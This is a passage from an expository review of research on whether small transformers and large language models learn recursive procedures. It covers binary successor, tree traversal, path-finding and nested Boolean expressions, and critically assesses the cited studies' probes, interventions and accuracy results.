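A network that followed the recursive definition would have to represent whether a number needs a carry, and it might also track the recursion depth. Zhang and colleagues looked for both by applying linear probes to the encoder's vectors, averaged over the whole input. Probes that predicted whether the number ended in 0 or 1 were only 51% to 66% accurate on new examples, depending on the digit order and learning rate. Accuracy for recursion depth was 13% or 14%.

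Probes on the vectors of individual tokens did somewhat better. In the decoder, they identified the current depth 53% or 54% of the time in natural order and 32% to 37% in reverse order. In the encoder, they scored 23% to 25% for three of the four networks and 52% for the natural-order network with the low learning rate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks showed no explicit sign of recursive pattern matching or of tracking depth.

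The conclusion may be right, but the probes are weak evidence for it. A network that adds one correctly must treat numbers ending in 0 differently from numbers ending in 1, so a probe that can barely distinguish them is missing information the network uses. Averaging over the input may have obscured that information, or the network may store it in a form a linear probe cannot detect. The interventions are much better evidence that the rule is not recursive.

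### A repair that requires knowing the flaw

If the network never learned the missing case because it was rare, more examples should help. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tried this with two families of numbers: those made entirely of ones, and those made of 10 followed only by ones, such as 1011, where the recursion ends at 10. They tested the networks on random strings of 18 to 41 digits and on members of the two families that were not in the training data.

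Duplicating the rare examples in the training data improved accuracy on them considerably in both digit orders, with little effect on other numbers. Enlarging the weight updates from the rare examples instead made the networks worse on ordinary numbers.

The reconstruction has trouble explaining the second family, 1011 and its longer relatives. The natural-order rule handles these numbers correctly, as the table above shows, so the missing line cannot explain errors on them. Perhaps the network locates the last 0 less reliably when it is so near the front of the number, which is rare in training. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether this is the cause.

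The success of the duplicated examples shows that the small network could handle the missing case, so a shortage of layers was not the obstacle. The repaired network may have learned only an exception, so this success does not show that it became recursive.

Zhang and colleagues point out a more serious limitation, which is that one has to know which inputs the network gets wrong to duplicate the right examples. They identified those inputs by understanding the network's algorithm. For the successor function, a careful tester might have tried 111 anyway, but few tasks have exceptions that are so easy to guess.

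A different training task avoided the problem. Zhang and colleagues taught networks to carry out one step of the recursion at a time, with a marker S showing where the function still has to act. In reverse order the steps for 111 are:

S111 → 0S11 → 00S1 → 0001

The last string is 1000 with its digits reversed. Transformers with one or two layers learned the single step essentially perfectly, including on strings up to 20 tokens longer than those in training. Repeating the step until S disappears would compute the whole function. The difficulty was therefore learning the complete procedure from inputs and final answers alone.

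A network can also learn to handle harder cases by training on its own answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, began by training a network on addition problems of up to 16 digits, written last digit first. In each round, the network answered problems one digit longer and then trained on those answers. It eventually reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy. Nobody had to list the edge cases, but the method works only if the new answers are mostly right. A network with the successor shortcut would answer every new all-ones number wrongly and then train on those wrong answers.

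### Pretrained models on the same task

The networks described so far were trained only to add one. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned five pretrained models, released between 2019 and 2022, on the same examples. Four were encoder-decoder models from the T5 family, and the fifth was GPT-2.

GPT-2 fitted its training data almost perfectly but generalised worse than the T5 models. T5-small did worse than the larger T5-base, ByT5-small (which reads text byte by byte) and CodeT5-small (which was pretrained on program code). Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading bytes helped ByT5 to ignore the usual meanings of the symbols, and that pretraining on code taught CodeT5 about nested structure. These explanations are plausible, but the models differ in several ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of each difference. Reverse order was easier than natural order for the pretrained models,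 as it was for the small ones.

The tests of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old. Zhang and colleagues gave them ten worked examples in the prompt and asked for the successor of a new number. Some prompts showed every step of the recursion and others only the final answer. These are the shares of problems that the models solved at the first attempt when the examples ran in order from one to ten:

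| Digit order and examples | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, answer only | 10% | 20% |
| Natural, all steps | 10% | 30% |
| Reverse, answer only | 5% | 20% |
| Reverse, all steps | 10% | 45% |

Seeing the steps helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5-turbo. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the digits with arbitrary letters so the models could not rely on what they had memorised about binary numbers. With letters, GPT-4's scores when shown all the steps fell to 20% in natural order and 30% in reverse order. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 problems per setting, so small differences mean little.

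GPT-4's most common error, at 71%, was failing to stop after it had changed a 0 into a 1. The small natural-order network stopped too early, and only on a narrow set of inputs. These results are therefore not evidence that GPT-4 used the same shortcut. Zhang and colleagues did not examine GPT-4's internal computations.

### Carries and loops in later studies

Later research found related difficulties in decimal addition. A column whose digits add to 9 is the decimal counterpart of a trailing 1, because it passes on any carry that reaches it. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last column. The correct answer is 402, but someone who overlooks the carry from 7 + 5 will start the answer with 3.

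Language models usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column sum to 10 or more, the model adds a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, it does not. If they sum to 9, the model has to guess.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models, behaved much as this predicts. Baeumel and colleagues gave them five groups of 100 problems, each with a different pattern of carries. The models did well in the three groups where one column of lookahead is enough, and struggled with the first digit in the two groups where the middle column adds up to 9. While the models were writing the first digit, probes could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

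Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to most of the models' actual scores. But the calculation assumes that all 19 possible column sums are equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, which would lower the prediction to 95%. The comparison between the five groups is better evidence because it does not depend on this assumption.

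Larger models from 2025 still made carrying errors when they had to give only the answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were "close carries", in which the model carried from a column totalling 9 or failed to carry from one totalling 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

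Bie and colleagues checked where the first error fell in problems with exactly 15 close-carry columns. The results were often close to what independent slips would produce, though several systems did better on the final column. By contrast, the small successor network failed every time on one identifiable class of inputs.

The study most closely related to the successor study is about the Collatz sequence, in which an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2 and an even number becomes n/2. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers to compute several steps at once. The task was to apply the odd rule until the result is even, then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. The number of times the odd rule applies equals the number of trailing ones in the starting number's binary form, which is three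 for 7 (111 in binary). The number of trailing ones also sets the recursion depth in the successor task.

The networks learned one group of binary endings after another. The network that read and wrote its numbers in base 11 was at least 96% accurate on inputs ending in 001 or 1011, below 1% on nearly everything else, and 37% overall. The best networks, using bases 24 and 32, reached 99.7%. In more than 90% of failures, the answer matched what the correct calculation would give with the wrong loop lengths. The networks generally used the longest loops they had learned so far.

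Charton and Narayanan argue that these networks learned mathematical properties of the problem rather than shortcuts or shallow statistics. Their evidence supports this for the loop lengths the networks had mastered. But a network that has to learn each new loop length separately is limited in depth, whereas the successor rule works at any depth as long as the number contains a 0. Changing the mix of training examples also did not greatly improve performance on the Collatz task, so the method that worked for the successor function may not work even on a closely related problem.

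## Tree traversal: which orders have a shortcut and which do not

The successor function calls itself once per step, so its subproblems form a line. A function on a binary tree calls itself on two branches and has to come back for the second after finishing the first. In the same two studies, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two functions that traverse a binary tree, which means listing every value in it once, in a fixed order.

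A binary tree is either empty or a node with a value v, a left subtree L and a right subtree R. The traversal of an empty tree is an empty list. For any other tree, the two orders are:

- preorder(v, L, R) = v, preorder(L), preorder(R)
- inorder(v, L, R) = inorder(L), v, inorder(R)

Suppose a tree has a at the top, b and c below a, and d and e below b. Preorder gives a b d e c, and inorder gives d b e a c.

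A transformer needs the tree as a string. The notation that Zhang and colleagues chose puts a node's value first, then its left subtree, then its right subtree, with a marker for each empty subtree. With a dot as the marker, the example becomes:

`a ( b ( d · · ) ( e · · ) ) ( c · · )`

Crossing out the brackets and dots leaves a b d e c, which is the preorder traversal. This works for every tree, however deep, because the notation lists each value before its subtrees. Copying the values from left to right is therefore an exact shortcut.

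Inorder has no such rule, as two smaller trees show:

- `a ( b · · ) ( c · · )` has the inorder traversal b a c
- `a ( b · ( c · · ) ) ·` has the inorder traversal b c a

The values appear in the order a b c in both strings. A rule that reads only the values must give both trees the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. A stack solves the problem. The procedure puts each value on the stack, and at each dot it removes the top value and writes it down:

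| Symbols read | Stack (top at right) | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | a, b, d | none |
| · | a, b | d |
| · | a | d b |
| e | a, e | d b |
| · | a | d b e |
| · | empty | d b e a |
| c | c | d b e a |
| · | empty | d b e a c |

One dot remains, and the traversal is over because the stack is empty. The value a comes first in the input but is not output until the whole left subtree is finished.

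Preorder is easy here only because of the notation. If each value were written between its subtrees, as in `((d) b (e)) a (c)`, copying would give the inorder traversal instead.

### Success on preorder, failure on inorder

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 random trees of depths 5 and 6, then tested them on 1,000 trees, 500 of each depth, whose shapes were not in the training data. The networks resembled those for the successor task but used vectors twice as long. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. The networks could do preorder traversals of unseen trees but failed completely on inorder traversals.

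The preorder result is not evidence of recursion, because the copying rule and the recursive rule give the same output on every tree. No preorder test can tell them apart, even with much deeper trees. The successor task differed because the input 111 could reveal the network's shortcut.

Other evidence does point to copying. In the first layer, the attention from output to input went to node values and skipped brackets and empty markers. In the second, it focused on the next value to copy. The failure on inorder traversal also points to copying, because the preorder and inorder definitions differ only in where they place the node's value v, and a model that had learned the recursion for one should not fail completely on the other.

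Zhang and colleagues suggest that inorder traversal has no clear shortcut without a stack or a larger network. The theorems on bounded brackets give reason for caution, because two layers can in principle match brackets by computing depths and looking them up. The failure on inorder shows only what a small network learned in training, and with all-or-nothing scoring, even occasional errors would make many of the longer lists count as wrong.

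When the task asks for a single yes-or-no answer, a network can do fairly well with a cue-based shortcut. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained to evaluate trees of random bits, which combine in groups of three at each level. It was 75% to 80% accurate on shallow trees and about 68% accurate at depth 6, matching a simple network that saw only the sum of the bits. The sum is a weaker predictor of the answer in deeper trees, so accuracy can decline with depth even in a network that ignores the tree structure.

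Traversal can also fail for reasons unrelated to depth. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had transformers write out a walk through a tree, deciding when to return to a parent node. The transformers learned to visit trees level by level, but not to follow each branch to its end before backtracking. The record of which children they had visited was scattered across their earlier output. Listing those children next to the current node solved the problem.

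On trees with k leaves directly under the root, accuracy fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is the chance of retrieving one item correctly. These trees have only one level of branching, so the errors came from the number of items to retrieve, not from nesting.

### One reduction at a time

Zhang and colleagues also split the traversal into reductions, each of which applies the definition once to every unfinished subtree. Leaving out empty subtrees, the example takes three reductions in inorder:

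1. inorder(b (d) (e)), a, inorder(c)
2. inorder(d), b, inorder(e), a, c
3. d, b, e, a, c

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that a network did well on a single step of a traversal, although the same set-up failed on the full task. They trained networks to perform one, two or three reductions at once, with the symbol UNROLL around any part still to be done. Networks that did more reductions at once ended training with a higher error.

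For preorder, by contrast, the networks in the 2024 study learned the full traversal better than the stepwise reductions. This would be odd if they worked recursively, since the full traversal consists of many such steps. Copying would explain the result, because only a partial traversal requires finding where each subtree ends.

Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual patching to find out which attention heads mattered. This method copies activity from one run into another, as Li and colleagues did with shuffles. Zhang and colleagues changed a token so that the network gave a different answer, then restored the original activity of one head at a time. The further this moved the output back towards the original answer, the more that head mattered. They tested separate moments in the task, such as the start of a copy, the end of the left subtree and the insertion of the root.

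The heads that read from the input into the output usually had the largest effect, while individual encoder heads had very little. In the inorder networks, one first-layer head attended ahead to brackets and empty markers, and another's attention moved steadily along the input. Both second-layer heads then attended to the token to be copied. When the bracket around a left subtree closed, attention jumped back to the root value that had to come next.

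The networks used different methods at different depths. With two reductions, the network can copy the value needed after a left subtree from the start of a bracketed sequence. With three, several parent values may be pending, and the network also attended to the UNROLL phrases it had completed, apparently to identify the next parent. This attention pattern was absent with two reductions. Zhang and colleagues compare these solutions to a fixed list of patterns, which can cover any chosen number of levels but not unlimited depth. Larger networks with more attention heads solved more complex cases, perhaps because different heads handled different bracket levels.

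This account has weaker support than the one for the successor function. Patching shows that a head affects the output, but researchers have to infer its role from attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues did not reconstruct the full circuit or use it to predict particular wrong answers. A more direct test would be to train a network on problems with two reductions and test it on problems with three.

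### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on stepwise traversal

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 the same kind of trees in prompts, at depths 3 to 6. Writing out every reduction raised GPT-4's first-attempt score on inorder from 70% to 85% at depth 3, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at depth 4 and from 50% to 10% at depth 5. On preorder at depth 5, GPT-4 scored 100% when it answered directly and 80% when it wrote out the steps. GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse on inorder, scoring 5% at depth 5 when it answered directly and 0% when it wrote out every step.

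A typical mistake on inorder traversal was to put a node's value before its left subtree, as in preorder. Zhang and colleagues think the models had learned tree traversal in pretraining and that faulty intermediate steps then caused errors.

These scores are weak evidence about later models. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give the final contents of a stack after a series of up to 30 insertions and removals. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which all reason before answering, answered every problem correctly. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, scored 55%.

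### An algorithm that climbs one level per layer

A network can also fail at depth while using a sound method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a network that finds paths in trees. The network receives the edges of a 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers with one attention head each and was trained on 150,000 trees. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

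The difficulty lies in the first step. In the example tree, the path from a to e could begin with b or c, and the edges leaving a do not show which is right. Working upwards from e avoids the choice, because every node has only one parent. The network does this, a method known as backward chaining:

1. In layer 1, the token for the lower end of each edge picks up the name of the upper end. The name of the goal, e, moves to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.
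2. In layer 2, the head finds the edge that leads down to e and copies its upper end, b, to the final position.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that leads down to b and copies a. Since a is the current node, the next step on the path is b.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that perform these lookups deduction heads. To test their account, they replaced a head's output with its output on another tree with the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head supplies only the name of that node, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

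The model can climb at most five levels because its first layer prepares the edges and each of the other five layers climbs one level. The lookup itself is correct at any depth, but a transformer needs a separately learned copy of it in every layer, whereas a recursive program can run the same few lines as often as necessary. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, because having to unroll a whole recursion in one pass pushes a network towards shortcuts.

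For longer paths, the network also climbed from other nodes in parallel, even before the goal appeared in the input, and then joined these pieces to the path from the goal. It did this parallel climbing at tokens with no useful content, such as commas. Replacing the contents of these tokens had little or no effect on paths of up to five edges but a significant effect on longer ones.

The last two layers also contained a heuristic that favoured children of the current node that were not leaves. If the goal is at least two steps away, the next node cannot be a leaf, but the heuristic does not settle the choice when both children have children of their own. That happens less often on long paths in such small trees, because a path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves five for side branches. The 99.7% score therefore does not show how far the main algorithm reaches.

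Path-finding is also easier than inorder traversal in one respect, because climbing towards the root leaves no unfinished branches to remember. The network's success at path-finding therefore does not show that a transformer would learn to use a stack.

### Why more layers may not be enough

In theory, a network can search much further than one level per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs, for a related task, a k-layer network that checks whether the goal lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. Six layers cover nine steps and ten layers cover 129, because each added layer joins stretches of path that earlier layers have already worked out.

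Training may not find even the slower method. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on graphs with several equally long branches leading from a centre. The model sees the end of one branch and must name that branch's first node. Each network trained on a single branch length and got feedback only on its final answer. An eight-layer transformer learned to plan up to three steps, and adding layers did not help. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. Each figure is the greatest depth at which the model did detectably better than chance, which does not mean it answered reliably.

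Language models that had learned the five-step task did better than chance at up to eight steps, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could learn from final answers alone. The trees in Brinkmann and colleagues' data had both short and long paths, which may have let their network learn short climbs first.

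On graphs deeper than those in training, the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were mostly nodes on the correct branch, but not the first node on it. A climb that starts at the goal and stops too early would produce this error. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict two tokens ahead also search backwards from the goal.

Models could solve problems with many more steps when they could write down the path they climbed. Xu and colleagues trained models to do this, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most the study tried. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that even a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task this way. The transformer writes the path from the goal up to the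 root, then writes it again in reverse. One head finds the next node, and another detects when the path has reached the root and the model should start reversing it.

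## Training experiments that separate nesting depth from length

In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He tried to separate the effects of nesting depth and length by training small networks on Boolean expressions and testing them on a grid of depth and length combinations. Other researchers have drawn more favourable conclusions from training on nested data, largely because they tested something different.

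### A grid of depths and lengths

The expressions are in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its operands and so needs no brackets. With `+` for "or", `*` for "and" and `-` for "not", the string `11+10+0-*+` means (1 or 1) or ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). Length is the number of operators. This example has length five and depth three.

A network of the GPT-2 type learned from expressions with at most five operators. Its accuracy on some of the tested combinations was as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

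| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | impossible | 64% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | impossible | impossible | 48% | 51% | 52% |

The grid does not support as strong a contrast between depth and length as the average correlations from these results suggest (−0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length). Zhiyuan He concludes from those averages that depth is by far the greater difficulty, but the correlations for length leave out the expressions with five operators, so they miss most of the initial drop. Including them changes the correlation from −0.31 to about −0.60 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth 5.

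A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. The network's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points from five to seven operators at depth 4, and by 29 points from depth 4 to depth 7 with ten operators.

Depth also has its own effect on accuracy. Among expressions with ten operators, accuracy was 80% at depth 4 and 62% at depth 5, although the network had trained on both depths. But the grid can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar depth, because an expression of depth 6 needs at least six operators and is therefore always longer than anything in training. A cleaner experiment would train a network on long expressions of limited depth, then test it on deeper ones of the same length.

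Position codes may explain part of the length effect, as they did in Liu and colleagues' networks. GPT-2 normally learns a separate code for each position, so training only on short strings leaves the codes for later positions untrained.

### Pattern matching or too few layers

Zhiyuan He also compared four network sizes, with four or eight layers and vectors of 128 to 512 numbers, at depths 5 to 10. At each depth, their accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. The study concludes from this that the networks rely on "surface-level pattern matching" and that the larger ones merely memorise more elaborate patterns.

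The same study contains evidence for a different explanation, in which each layer resolves one level of nesting and the network runs out of layers. To look for this, Zhiyuan He applied the output layer of a six-layer network to the vectors from earlier layers, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. The readings below are for the correct answer, "true":

| Expression | Depth | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
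|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `101*+` | 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| `110*1*+` | 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| `10-0*1*+` | 4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| `110*-0*1*+` | 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The correct answer appears later for deeper expressions. Adding a sixth operator without adding depth left the readings almost unchanged, which is expected if the network handles separate branches in parallel. Taken at face value, these results show that the network evaluates expressions level by level, which is hard to explain as surface-level pattern matching.

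The readings are limited evidence, though, because every expression in the table has the form "1 or (…)", which is true whatever the nested part contains. The network could get the answer from the first 1 and the final `+`. The expressions of depths 3, 4 and 5 also all become clear at layer 5, and there is only one example of each depth up to 4. Expressions of the form "0 or (…)" would be a better test because their answer depends on the nested part.

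The eight-layer networks handled no deeper nesting than the four-layer ones, which is evidence against the explanation that the networks had too few layers. If each layer resolved one level, the eight-layer networks should have reached deeper. This evidence isn't decisive, because the training expressions went no deeper than five levels. Training didn't reward an eight-layer network for using its extra layers on a sixth level, so it could have learned a sound method that stops at five.

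The remaining explanation is pattern matching, which would be more convincing if someone could identify the pattern. The results don't fit one obvious candidate, a rule that reads only the outermost operator. This rule has to guess when that operator is "not", so it would score about 67% at every depth if the three operators are equally common in that position and their operands are independent and equally often true and false. The network's accuracy fell to about 50% at depth 7, so it wasn't using even this cue reliably.

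The data therefore do not show whether the network evaluates short expressions level by level but fails on longer ones, or recognises patterns that occur only in short expressions. Boolean answers are poor evidence for deciding between these explanations, because different errors can produce the same wrong "true". Wrong answers in arithmetic could be more informative, because a particular wrong number might match the result of a calculation that skips one level.

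### Solving one level at a time

Zhiyuan He's remedy is to have networks solve only the innermost pieces of an expression, then feed the shortened expression back in. One network, the locator, marks where each solvable piece ends. A piece is solvable when it consists of an operator and operands that are already plain values. A second network, the replacer, works out those pieces and copies everything else.

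The expression `11+10*-0*1*+` means (1 or 1) or (((not (1 and 0)) and 0) and 1). It takes five rounds:

| Round | Expression | Solvable pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `11+10*-0*1*+` | `11+` is 1, `10*` is 0 | `10-0*1*+` |
| 2 | `10-0*1*+` | `0-` is 1 | `110*1*+` |
| 3 | `110*1*+` | `10*` is 0 | `101*+` |
| 4 | `101*+` | `01*` is 0 | `10+` |
| 5 | `10+` | `10+` is 1 | `1` |

In each round, the procedure cuts the expression after every marked piece, reverses each segment so that the solvable piece comes first, and gives the segments to the replacer separately. In round 3, the segment `110*` becomes `*011`. The replacer turns `*01` into 0 and copies the remaining 1, which gives `01`. Reversing that gives `10`, and joining it to the rest of the expression, `1*+`, gives `101*+`.

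Zhiyuan He compared the loop with a four-layer network that had to give the answer directly, after training on depths up to five. The comparison covered three tasks:

- On Boolean expressions of depth 12, the loop scored 66.7% and the direct network 51.8%.
- In arithmetic on three-digit numbers, where only the last three digits of each result count, the direct network was close to 0% by depth 8. The loop declined more slowly.
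- In the third task, each value is a string of four bits that gives a formula's truth value in four cases. The loop was again more accurate than the direct network, in tests up to depth 10.

The Boolean result is weaker than it sounds, because a guess is right half the time. If the loop was in effect guessing whenever it failed, it actually evaluated only about a third of the depth-12 expressions.

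Repetition alone did not help. When a single network had to rewrite the whole expression in each round, without the separate locator and replacer, accuracy on the Boolean task fell to zero by depth 8. Splitting the work makes each network's job much simpler. In postfix notation, `+` or `*` is ready to evaluate when the two items before it are plain values, and `-` is ready when the item before it is a plain value. The locator can therefore look for a short local pattern and ignore the nesting.

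The partly solved expression also records the remaining work, which would otherwise require a stack. The designer supplied both this arrangement and the instruction to repeat, so the model did not have to learn either in training. The loop's success is good evidence that breaking up the task helps, but it does not show that a transformer can learn recursion from inputs and answers.

### A depth effect that does not require a stack

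In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) found that nesting depth can cause errors even when the right prediction does not depend on it. They trained small transformers on strings such as `((a))(a)`. After an opening bracket, their grammar produces another opening bracket 80% of the time and the letter `a` 20% of the time. These odds are the same at every depth, so a network could make the ideal prediction from the last symbol alone.

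They then extended the input either by repeating `(a)`, which makes a string longer but no deeper, or by repeating `(`, which adds a level with every symbol. The networks' predictions stayed close to the correct odds on the flat strings, but on the nested ones the error grew with depth, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200 on the scale that Schulz and colleagues used. Putting other material before the run of opening brackets made almost no difference, even when that material was ungrammatical.

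This prediction doesn't require a stack, so rarity is a more likely cause of failures at depth than the lack of a stack, which people often blame. Under the grammar's probabilities, about one outermost bracket in 70 contains nesting as deep as 20 levels, and about one in 56,000 reaches 50. Long flat strings are also rare, but they consist of familiar pieces. A hundred opening brackets in a row, with no letters or closing brackets between them, resemble almost nothing in training. The test therefore changes the mix of symbols along with the depth.

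Schulz and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the right weights, but they do not rule out that networks of this size are unable to represent the whole grammar. Suitable weights must exist for the prediction they tested, because the last symbol is enough to make it.

They also gave arithmetic problems to GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. It solved all five long chains of shallow expressions but only two of five expressions nested to depth 7. The version that reasons before answering solved every problem. Five problems of each kind are too few to show much, and the deep ones could also involve harder arithmetic. In the published examples, the answer to the shallow problem is 707449/1260, while the answer to the deep one is 892410719/448320600.

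### Grammars with a fixed number of levels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached a much more positive conclusion after training 12-layer GPT-2-style networks on strings from artificial grammars. They report that the networks learned the grammars by something like dynamic programming, which stores the answers to small subproblems and combines them into answers to larger ones.

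Their main grammars have seven levels. The top level contains one starting symbol, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols from the next level down. In the harder grammars, the bottom level consists of the digits 1, 2 and 3. The strings are usually a few hundred digits long and can reach 3⁶ = 729. They are hard to parse because the same short run of digits can come from several different symbols, so identifying a group often requires looking at its neighbours.

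Dynamic programming handles this by recording which symbols could have produced each stretch of the string. Suppose a rule expands A into B followed by C. If digits 1 to 4 can come from B and digits 5 to 9 from C, then digits 1 to 9 can come from A. A network that computes this at digit 9 must retrieve what it stored about B at digit 4.

Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of both the storage and the retrieval. Probes on a network's last layer could identify which symbol each digit came from at every level. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the level, for a network whose position codes reflect the distance between tokens, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network. Information about symbols near the top of the tree appeared only in later layers, as one would expect if the network builds large groups from smaller ones.

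The evidence for retrieval comes from attention. Some heads attend more to tokens at a certain distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring groups, where a dynamic-programming method would need to retrieve information.

These findings are correlations, and another of their experiments weakens the argument from attention. They trained a network in which every head takes a plain average over a fixed number of preceding tokens, so it cannot single out the ends of groups. It still matched the hardest grammar's probabilities more closely than the standard GPT-2 design did, and the probes worked about as well on it as on the network with distance-based codes. A network can therefore learn much of the structure without attending selectively to the ends of groups. Allen-Zhu and Li say that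 identifying the specific algorithm is nearly impossible because dynamic programming has so many possible implementations.

Even if their interpretation is right, it conflicts less with the failures on deeper inputs than it appears to. All the strings from one of these grammars have the same depth, and the test strings came from the same grammars as the training strings, so the models were never tested on greater depths than they were trained on.

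Each level also has its own symbols and rules, so no symbol contains another of the same kind. Structural recursion applies one function at every level, but a network can learn these grammars with a separate procedure for each level. The path-finding network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied similarly learned a copy of the same lookup in each layer. An eighth level would have new rules, which the network could not have learned.

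Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had far more training data and feedback. They trained on 4.9 billion tokens of fresh strings, with feedback on every token. Zhiyuan He used 9,000 training expressions for each of the three tasks that compared the loop with the direct network, and the direct Boolean network got feedback on only one bit per expression. With enough data and layers, a transformer may well learn a method that is sound for a fixed number of levels, but that method isn't guaranteed to work one level deeper.

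### One layer used many times

A network that applies the same layer repeatedly doesn't need a separate procedure for each level of nesting. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a very small network of this kind for fully bracketed expressions. "Circuit" in the title means the tree of operators in an expression.

Each pass through the layer removes one level of nesting. On ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the first pass works like this:

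1. The network keeps a running count that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing bracket. The highest count marks the innermost parts, (1 or 0) and (not 0).
2. Within each of these parts, attention adds up the vectors of the operator and its operands and places the sum at the operator's position.
3. The feed-forward part looks up the value of each sum. Both parts have the value 1.
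4. The network replaces the two parts with their values and copies everything else, which leaves (1 and 1).

The second pass turns (1 and 1) into 1, and the network stops because no brackets remain. Ito and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this procedure is correct for Boolean expressions of any depth.

They also trained the network from random weights, but its design already included much of the procedure, including the running count, the selection of the highest count, the restriction of attention to one innermost part at a time, the copying and the stopping rule. The network had to learn which symbols raise or lower the count, which symbols to combine at an operator, and what each operator does to its operands. For Boolean expressions, these take 7, 56 and 217 parameters respectively, 280 in total.

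The training data contained only expressions of depths 1 and 2. Nine of ten training runs on the Boolean task succeeded, and those networks correctly evaluated every test expression at depths 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 symbols. Accuracy was also 100% for addition and multiplication modulo 10, and for ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations such as taking the maximum or median of a list.

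To test whether the brackets and the repeated layer were enough by themselves, Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same expressions. These networks had normal attention and no built-in bracket counter, and the researchers gave them the number of passes each test expression needed. In the runs that learned the training depths, Boolean accuracy was 98% to 100% at depth 2, depending on the position codes, but fell to between 50% and 61% at depth 3. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* reports much better results for a different looped network on Boolean expressions, but that network had trained on depths 1 to 8. Training on two depths was apparently not enough for an ordinary looped transformer to learn a rule that works at every depth.

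Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the built-in machinery, which determines where to work next, so the network only has to learn small, local operations. The machinery also restricts what the network can compute. Adding up the vectors discards the order of the operands, which makes 5 − 1 and 1 − 5 look the same, so the arithmetic task had no subtraction. The method also needs brackets around every operation. Ito and colleagues point out that without them the network would have to infer the structure itself, and their proof would no longer apply.

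## Experiments with planted cues in step-by-step traces

Ito and colleagues built a network that attends to one innermost part of an expression at a time. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Chenxiao Yang, Zhiyuan Li, David McAllester and Nathan Srebro tested whether a similar restriction changes the rule an ordinary transformer learns. They also planted misleading cues in the training data so they could predict which wrong answers a cue-based shortcut would produce.

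The networks in these experiments write out every intermediate step, and each step is a small operation such as doubling a digit. Their failures are therefore less likely to come from having too few layers than those of networks that must give the answer at once.
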